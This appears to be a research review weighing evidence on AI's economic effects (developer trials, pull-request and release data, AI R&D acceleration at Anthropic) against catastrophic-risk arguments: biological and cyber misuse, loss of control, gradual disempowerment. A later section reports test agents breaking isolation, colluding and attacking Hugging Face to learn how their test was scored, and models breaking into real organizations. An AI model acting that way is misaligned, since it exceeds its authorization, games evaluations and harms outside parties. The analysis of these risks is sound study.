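Trials with programmers have given mixed results. In a trial with 96 Google engineers, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) estimated that AI cut the time needed for a complex programming task by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. In that trial, 16 developers did 246 tasks on mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the tasks were randomly assigned to allow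 or forbid AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) published these results in February.

| Trial | Developers | Time taken with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025 | 10 of the original 16 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
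| Late 2025 | 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

AI seems to have gone from slowing the original developers down to speeding them up, but the confidence intervals for both later estimates include zero effect. METR also considers the new data unreliable, largely because AI had become so popular. Many developers stayed out of the trial because they refused to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some others. Of the developers who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

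Leaving out the tasks where AI helps most could greatly reduce the measured saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves half an hour on each of seven tasks and eight hours on each of the other three, or 27.5% of her total time. If she keeps those three out of the trial, METR would measure a saving of 5%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. A reanalysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), gives this some support. It estimates a speedup of 6% across all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers could evidently tell, to some extent, which tasks suited AI, as they would have needed to do to hold back the tasks it would speed up most.

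Better AI tools probably explain part of the change between METR's two trials, but the results don't show how much, because the tasks and most of the developers were also different. Many of the new developers worked on newer and smaller projects. Some ran several AI agents at once and had trouble saying how long any one task took.

Asking people how much AI helps them avoids these problems but introduces a worse one, because people can misjudge the effect. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, and the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they had in mind the 2025 trial, in which developers were wrong even about whether AI had saved them time.

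### From code to finished software

Trials of single tasks also can't show what happens to a whole company as its employees get used to AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for colleagues to review and add to the product. The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use, so the researchers think its results are closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

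The company reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. Because some of that increase might have happened without AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the gain came later as the developer used it more.

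The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted estimated the average effect of adoption at 1.14 and 1.18, neither of which was conventionally statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that these methods underestimate the effect because they attribute the company's surge in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI.

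The median pull request grew from 35 lines of code to 61, so developers don't seem to have inflated the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests as a whole, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

At He and colleagues' company, AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, where the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. This may help explain the slowdown in METR's 2025 study, whose developers all worked on mature projects. However, the company's newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.

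The main burden was reviewing the additional code. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many to review. To keep up, the company used AI reviewers and checked code less carefully. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

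The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, which suggests that the lighter checking did no immediate damage, though it could still have let through defects that take longer to surface. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites less reassuring figures from the analytics firm Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers. Output per developer also rose, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster.

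Spending on the main AI tool rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, to $856 per developer per month. At 44.3 pull requests per developer per month, that is about $19 per pull request. The tool still cost much less than the time people spent checking its work.

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output at each stage of development for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

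| Output | Multiple after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a "weak link" model, in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. How much the total grows depends on how easily one can substitute for the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when neither can replace the other at all. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25. If the two inputs mattered equally at the start, the output of one stage would be

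$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where *A* is the code coming in, *H* is human effort, and both begin at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and so does an unlimited amount, because by then the people reviewing and releasing the code set the pace. (The equal weights are only an illustration.)

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. More new apps appeared overall from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The additional apps might have been bad, or people might not have found them yet. The data leave out software that companies build for internal use or sell to other businesses, where AI's effect could be larger.

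The share of code that AI writes is even less informative about output. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI wrote 29% of the Python functions that American developers published, and that this raised output by only 3.6%. Much of the AI-written code must have replaced code that people would otherwise have written.

### What people hand over to AI

AI has advanced furthest in software, so results there may not carry over to other jobs. Evidence for a wider range of occupations comes mostly from AI companies' records of how customers use their products. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts samples of conversations with Claude by task and by whether the user collaborated with the model or handed the task over. According to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), the split in the January edition was nearly even, with slightly more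 collaboration.

Businesses that build Claude into their own software delegate more to it than people who use the chat website. In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77% of this business use as automation, compared with about 50% of use on the website. Businesses probably connect a model to their systems for tasks that need little discussion, so these figures don't show that they trust AI more with the same work.

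The January edition also found that workers in 49% of jobs could use AI for at least a quarter of their tasks, up from 36% in early 2025. Anthropic says use was still concentrated in certain tasks, mostly related to coding. A job can therefore count toward the 49% even if only a few of its workers use Claude.

Counting tasks also doesn't measure how well Claude does them. Anthropic therefore made a second estimate that weights each task by its importance to the job and by Claude's success rate. If people use Claude on tasks that make up half of a job, and it succeeds 60% of the time, the weighted share is 30%. Data entry clerks and database architects had high shares. Claude's success rate fell as tasks got longer, as it does in METR's tests.

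In a newer survey, from Anthropic's June 2026 edition, about half of roughly 9,700 Claude users said that AI could already handle at least half of their work tasks, and 35% expected it to handle most or nearly all of them within a year, according to the consulting firm Enterprise DNA. These people had chosen to use Claude, so they are a poor guide to workers in general. Anthropic (2026) found that the users who delegated the most were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security. They may be right, or AI may appeal most to people who don't expect it to hurt them.

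None of these figures measures job losses. Economists usually look for job losses by comparing employment in occupations that use a lot of AI with employment in occupations that use little. But the occupations that use a lot are largely desk jobs, which are also the easiest to do remotely. If employers cut remote staff or moved their jobs abroad, the comparison would give much the same result as if AI had replaced them. Limiting the comparison to occupations that are equally easy to do remotely would remove some of this confusion, but changes in interest rates or in demand for an industry's products could still distort the results.

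### How much AI speeds up AI research

Researchers watch AI companies' own work more closely than any other workplace, because AI that speeds up AI research could make all its other abilities improve faster. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code Claude writes has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic, as it did at the company that He and colleagues studied.

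In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4, or "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at least at AL3, where AI collaborates closely with people, and none was at AL5.

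The 26% is the share of Anthropic's AI R&D work that Claude leads, not the increase in research speed or the share of researchers replaced. Someone still has to write the instruction and judge the result, and if that takes most of the effort, Claude could lead a task without saving much time. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the field has no standard method for measuring this and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

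*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several measures to supplement benchmarks, including the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labor. If AI were taking over from researchers, spending should shift from salaries to computers. This share doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of who led a task, but it could also rise for other reasons, such as a decision to train larger models.

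In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's earlier report on the risks of automated research, from February, didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR objected partly because a staff survey was small and because people have difficulty estimating their own productivity.

From August 12 to October 29, METR researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. In a report published on November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

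Much of the evidence comes from benchmark scores, which Anthropic combines using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the combined scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had published lower estimates only weeks earlier, of at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in that for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

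Those unreleased models could also explain why Epoch's public index, which rose at a steady 14 points a year up to September 2026, shows no such acceleration. Alternatively, Anthropic may have sped up while the field as a whole did not. The public index follows whichever company is ahead, so another company could improve quickly by catching up without accelerating the index.

METR cautions that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It adds that the estimate could be too low for the future if AI takes over more of the research. Outsiders can't examine most of the best evidence, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and used that right heavily. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic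 co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the details would help other companies speed up too.

Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects on their own work. In informal polls, those who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. But even if the employees were right about the tasks they had in mind, the company could be moving only twice as fast. Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup when AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged:

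$$\text{overall speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast, the whole job goes about twice as fast. If that 55% took no time at all, the job would still go only 2.2 times as fast.

Researchers disagree about how strictly this limit applies. Thomas Kwa of METR uses the amount of code to test it. Suppose coding takes half of researchers' time and every project needs a fixed mix of coding and other work. If coding became instant, researchers could spend all their time on the other work and finish twice as many projects, which would use twice as much code. If the amount of code more than doubled, some of it would be code they wouldn't have bothered to write before, such as quick tests of minor ideas. That extra code might have some value, but less than the same amount of code had before. Not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR accept his assumptions.

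### Two research projects without human help

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and that its fully autonomous contributions are still minor. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how agents perform without researchers. They gave an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credits for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as conference reviewers would.

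The agents completed all the engineering on their own, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas much like the original authors', then abandoned them after testing them on small datasets they had built by hand or generated artificially. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, and they finished with time to spare and less than half of the model budget spent.

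The agents also had AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. The AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of redesigning the research. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness, nearly all of the same problems appeared.

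Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written what they were grading. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Bias alone is unlikely to explain such low scores, but the study has no human baseline. The original authors worked for months, and a capable researcher with only six days might have been rejected too. Newer models may do better, as Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra did on other tests.

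These results are consistent with METR's. An agent that does the engineering well but can't tell when a project is going wrong could save an experienced researcher a lot of time and still produce poor research by itself.

### Why high scores can have small effects

Some of the gap between test scores and economic effects comes from comparing different quantities. GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate of 84.9% on GDPval's office tasks doesn't measure how much more offices would produce by using it. Still, one might expect AI that good at so many tasks to have a larger effect than the studies of finished work have found. People usually offer five explanations: firms are slow to adopt AI, checking its work takes too long, it is unreliable, it lacks information that employees have, or it can't do important parts of the work.

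Slow adoption explains small effects across the economy much better than it explains small effects among people who already use AI. Demirer and colleagues found that releases rose by only 30% among developers who had adopted the tools. But gains can keep growing after adoption. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the estimated effect grew from 1.51 times after three months of use to 1.99 times after nine, so a study that stops early will miss much of the gain.

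There is strong evidence from software that checking AI's work takes a lot of time, and several studies find that reviewers can't keep up. The work needs checking because AI is unreliable, and the experiment with consultants shows why a quick look isn't enough. Review would take little time if errors were rare or easy to spot. A firm can also save time by checking less, as the company in He and colleagues' study did, but it may take years to discover the consequences.

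Missing information matters in at least some cases, as it did for the agents on APEX-Agents that did not search a project's messages. The small gains on old code also suggest that it matters, because people who have maintained a program for years know things about it that nobody wrote down.

The research projects are better evidence of a real limit on ability. The agents had the question, plenty of money and a list of what was wrong with their work, but they still didn't change their approach. Neither slow adoption nor the cost of human review can explain that. Missing information could explain part of it, since experienced researchers develop a sense of what makes a good paper, and no instructions fully convey it.

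A fairly simple experiment could separate most of these explanations. A firm could give the same sample of real assignments to an AI system with only the written requests, to the same system with all relevant company records, and to a competent newcomer with only the written requests. It would repeat the AI attempts several times and record how long an experienced employee needed to check and correct each result.

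| Explanation | What the firm would see |
|---|---|
| Missing information | The AI does much better with the records, and the newcomer fails without them too |
| Limits of ability | The newcomer succeeds on assignments where the AI fails every time, even with the records |
| Unreliability | The AI succeeds on some attempts at an assignment and fails on others |
| Checking costs | The AI's work is usually right, but confirming that takes nearly as long as doing the job |
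| Slow adoption | The AI saves a lot of time in the experiment, but few employees use it for such work |

More than one of these could be true, and the mix would probably vary between assignments. The results also wouldn't show whether customers wanted the extra output, and a lack of demand may be the problem with the new apps.

The experiment covers only one moment, so it can't show whether later gains come from better models or from people learning to use them. He and colleagues tried to separate the two and couldn't, because each new model arrived while employees were rapidly using more AI. When they entered a fake release date in August 2025, a month with no new model, the analysis showed an effect as large as those of the real releases. A company could get a clearer answer by keeping some teams on an old model for several months while others upgrade.

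## Which catastrophic risks depend on general ability

None of the evidence so far shows AI matching people across most of the work they do. Some people take that as a reason not to worry about catastrophe. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. Only an AI system that rivals people across a broad range of tasks could cause a catastrophe.
2. Current AI does not rival people that broadly.
3. Therefore we can discount the risk of catastrophe from AI.

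The second premise fits most of the test results, although most human work remains untested. Even if both premises are true, they support a conclusion only about today's systems. The argument covers the next ten years only if AI also stays narrow, or broadens slowly enough for people to prepare.

Catastrophes could happen in several ways, and the abilities AI needs depend on what people contribute, so the first premise is too simple. A person who uses AI as a weapon can supply money, judgment and physical labor, so the AI only has to supply what that person lacks. An AI system acting against everyone's wishes would have to supply far more itself.

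### Biological misuse

Someone trying to make a dangerous virus would need biological knowledge and laboratory skill, but would not need an AI that can also do unrelated tasks such as legal drafting. Models already have much of the knowledge. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests them on a set of biology questions on which people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38%. It reports that the best models score far higher.

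Novices can use AI's knowledge of biology, at least at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little relevant experience a range of biology problems. With AI, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had answered, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

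*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. Participants spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 working without guidance on five laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The main outcome was how many people completed the three central tasks.

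| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Central tasks, as the researchers assumed in planning | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Central tasks, as experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Central tasks, actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Growing cells, one of the central tasks, actual result | 55.3% | 68.8% |

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have come out ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it. People with AI tended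 to get further through the steps. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. The models date from mid-2025, and 40% of the people who had AI never uploaded a picture for it to examine. But the trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to combine the tasks into a single project.

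In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's organizers says that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. He adds that the trial directly tests only one danger, that AI might enable novices to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. Nobody has run a comparable trial of whether AI helps a team of experts design something new, and one would be much harder to run. Forecasters also don't expect the risk of an outbreak to rise in proportion to novices' success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they would associate a fivefold improvement from AI in a future trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

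The first premise is therefore wrong about biology, because nothing in the process requires competence across many occupations. The evidence is consistent with a more modest claim, that models are still poor at teaching hands-on skills. This weakness gives some protection against novices, but none against a trained biologist who already has those skills.

### Attacks on computer networks

An attack on a computer network needs no laboratory, so an agent may be able to carry out all of it. AISI tests this on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus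 4.6, averaged 16.

A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It also completed a second range, modeled on a network that controls industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. These rates are very uncertain because there were so few attempts. Three successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

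The simulated networks were easy targets because AISI let the models start inside the network, included no defenders, and did not penalize the models for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems but cannot say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

Breaking into one careless company is also far from catastrophic. To cause mass deaths, an attacker would probably have to disable something that lives depend on, such as a power grid, or hit a huge number of targets at once. Skill in law or nursing wouldn't help much with either, but running thousands of copies of the same narrow system might, unless defenders used AI to find and fix the weaknesses first.

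Developers can restrict who uses their best models, but this only delays wider access to similar capabilities. In July 2026, AISI found that an open-weight model was 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on its cyber tests, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't take it back or monitor how they use it.

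### Loss of control

For AI to take power from people, it would need more than one specialty. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes three properties that would make a system worth worrying about:

- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy, engineering, hacking and persuasion.
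- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans to reach its objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: its model is good enough to predict what would happen if it gained more power, or if people tried to switch it off.

Because power is useful for almost any goal, Carlsmith worries that a system with all three properties and the wrong objectives would have a reason to seek it and to resist correction. He says this doesn't require "human-level AI" or AGI, and that many smaller systems could together have the first of these properties. A system could have all three without being able to nurse a patient or judge a painting.

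For the tasks that do count, however, the system has to beat the best humans. AI may already do so at persuasion by text, since it beat elite debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. It probably doesn't at scientific research, since reviewers rejected both papers that agents produced for Kirgis and colleagues. Carlsmith also admits that some systems that meet his conditions might not be very threatening, even in large numbers. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) instead requires AI to perform many important tasks at or above human level. This condition requires less skill at each task but puts more weight on breadth.

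A defender of the argument from narrowness could reply that taking over would involve many steps, and that a system with uneven abilities would eventually fail at one of them. The agents tested in OSWorld 2.0, for example, dropped constraints and lost track of long tasks. A system with those weaknesses would give people many chances to stop it. This reply is strong if the system works alone, but weaker if it can persuade people, or use other AI systems, to do what it does badly.

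Carlsmith's probabilities show roughly how much his risk estimate depends on capability. In 2021 he gave a 65% chance that systems with all three properties would become possible and affordable by 2070, and about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by then, which he had raised to more than 10% by May 2022. In the 2021 estimate, the remaining steps in his argument had a combined probability of about 5/65, or 8%. If he had been certain that such systems would arrive, his estimate would therefore have risen only from 5% to 8%. This calculation holds the later steps fixed, but in practice faster progress would leave less time to learn how to build such systems safely. Most of his doubt was about those later steps, such as whether safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones and whether people could correct failures in time.

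### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their cyber abilities launched an unauthorized attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Their main purpose seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests going back to April.

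These systems caused harm without being fully general. One of the three Anthropic systems was Claude Opus 4.7, which failed tasks on Agents' Last Exam mostly because it misunderstood the work or approached it badly. An AI can be unable to finish an expert's project and still gain unauthorized access to computer systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also cooperated on a plan that no person had approved, which is part of what worries people about loss of control.

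The incidents were not catastrophes, and the agents' aims seem to have been small. Carlsmith's argument concerns power-seeking that causes more than $1 trillion of damage in total. He distinguishes systems that only do damage from systems that work to gain and keep power. The first kind can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it doesn't resist attempts to stop it. An agent trying to find out how a test is scored has little reason to seek lasting control.

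The delay in identifying the source is more troubling, because people can't correct a system if they don't know what it is doing. The attack on Hugging Face ended on July 13 and the company disclosed it on July 16, but OpenAI didn't find out until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

How often agents exceed their instructions is hard to estimate from these incidents. They happened in hacking tests, so they are weak evidence about what an agent would do when asked to keep a company's books. Estimating a rate would also require knowing how many similar tests went as planned.

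### Gradual loss of human influence

AI might also displace people without attacking anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that human influence over society could erode until people can no longer recover it, even without any single transformative advance in AI. For example, a government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated. If most of its revenue came from companies run by AI, it would have less reason to do so.

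*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) draws on the evolutionary argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) to predict a similar loss of human influence. Natural selection works wherever things vary, pass on their traits, and spread at different rates. AI systems meet these conditions because developers release different versions and build new ones from old ones, and some versions spread more widely than others. According to the overview, this process would favor "selfish" traits, which expand AI's influence at people's expense, whether or not the AI intends this. For example, an AI that helps people build a more intelligent successor counts as selfish if the successor is harder to understand, because people then have less control over it.

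The comparison with evolution is imperfect because people choose which AI systems to copy, much as a breeder chooses which dogs to breed. They could favor safe systems, but testing AI can't show whether companies and governments would do so while competing with rivals who don't.

Of all these dangers, gradual loss of human influence depends most on AI being able to do many kinds of work. People have bargaining power as long as much of the economy needs them. For them to lose influence, employers would also have to choose AI over people, so the low scores on freelance projects and the modest rise in finished software are more reassuring here than for cyberattacks. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped at today's level, people would probably keep most of their influence.

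### Whether one system has to do everything

In this scenario, AI systems need to be broad only as a group, since a thousand specialized programs could replace people as thoroughly as one general program. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) builds on this idea. It proposes picturing advanced AI as "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform some task, rather than as a single mind pursuing its own goals. In a talk at EA Global (2018), Drexler said that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose here as "general" does in AGI. Agents would be among the products of this technology but not at its center.

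On this view, AI could automate nearly all human tasks without producing one system that plans for itself across all of them. That would make a takeover by a single agent less likely, but it would not prevent a gradual loss of human influence, and a criminal could still misuse an individual service.

Keeping the services separate may also be difficult. Carlsmith allows that many systems, none of which plans, could together act as a planner. Clients who want a whole project done will pay someone to connect the pieces. Developers have meanwhile departed from what Drexler described by selling single models that do many kinds of work. But a company that gives such a model one limited task at a time is using it much as Drexler imagined.

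Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, argues in his essay Keep the Future Human that the combination of high intelligence, generality and autonomy makes AI systems highly risky. He says developers must not build such systems until they can guarantee that they are secure. In an interview with TWiT, he said that only humans currently combine all three properties. He wants developers to build "Tool AI" instead, which people can control and which he thinks could provide almost everything they want from AI.

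Aguirre's account explains why nobody fears a chess program, which has superhuman skill but no breadth. It explains the risk of misuse less well, because an obedient, narrow tool for designing viruses would be dangerous if someone malicious used it. Autonomy is also easier to add than the account suggests. In the interview, Aguirre described current AI as tools that wait for a request. That is true of a language model by itself, but an ordinary harness can keep the same model working for hours.

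A narrow system that excelled at AI research and little else might also speed up the development of successors that could do almost anything. AI research is mostly done on computers, and software can check many of its results. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this speedup may have begun, although AI still mainly assists researchers. If so, AI's weakness in other fields is poor evidence of how long that weakness will last.

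### From present limits to future risk

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave the best-known version of the argument from narrowness. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he saw no realistic path from current work to the outcomes people feared. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he compared worrying about evil superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars when nobody had even landed there, and added that AI was "still very limited". He repeated the comparison in March 2016, but said at the same event that he expected AI to take people's jobs (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*).

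Andrew Ng compared worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A commenter in the forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* objects that Ng chose a problem that would obviously be absurd to work on now. Ng therefore assumes that work on AI risk would be equally pointless, which is the point in dispute. Mars would also fill up slowly enough for everyone to see the problem coming, and AI might not give as much warning.

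AISI's tests show how short the warning can be. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If a dangerous ability required completing tasks 16 times as long as today's models can manage, it would be four doublings away. That would take about 19 months at this rate, or 32 months at the 8-month doubling time that AISI had estimated in November 2025.

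Nobody knows whether either rate will continue, and AISI doesn't present its trend as a prediction. The trend is also getting harder to measure, because only six of the tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them.

How much warning people need depends on how long they take to prepare. According to METR, the biology trial needed four people's dedicated work for more than a year, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. The results came out six months after the trial ended, when the models tested were already out of date. Safeguards take time too. The filters that companies recently built against chemical and biological misuse probably took teams of engineers months. If a government waited for a trial to prove the danger before asking for safeguards, they could easily come too late.

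This argument for preparing early holds even if catastrophe is unlikely. Ng may have been right in 2015 that there was little useful work to do. By his account, nearly all the value of deep learning still came from supervised learning, in which a system learns from labeled examples. Researchers can now test safeguards on the agents of 2026, which did not exist then.

### Doubts that don't depend on narrowness

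There are better reasons to doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe than the failures of current models. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, examines the claims that superhuman AI systems would have goals, that those goals would probably be bad, and that the systems could overpower humanity. Among other objections, she finds the idea of goal-directedness vague and questions whether AI systems would necessarily develop goals fundamentally opposed to human values. If she is right, even a fully general AI might be safe, and no benchmark of general ability could show whether it was.

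*Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) argues that existing work already answers Grace's objections or that a slightly different version of the x-risk argument avoids them. Jenner and Treutlein think current methods of giving AI the right goals are probably not good enough to prevent a catastrophe. But they don't discuss in detail how hard the problem is or when a catastrophe might happen, so they defend the argument without showing that the risk is high.

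Carlsmith accepts part of Grace's complaint, listing confusion about concepts such as planning and agency among the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead. The Hugging Face attack makes this vagueness matter a little less, because it shows that agents can work together toward an end that nobody gave them, whether or not we call them goal-directed. It doesn't show that such ends would last beyond a single test or grow into a desire for power.

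*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) accepts that AI could transform society, as electricity and the internet did, but rejects the view of it as a separate species or a potential superintelligence. It uses "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a recommendation about how to treat AI. The workplace studies support the description, since AI has increased the amount of code written much more than the amount of software finished.

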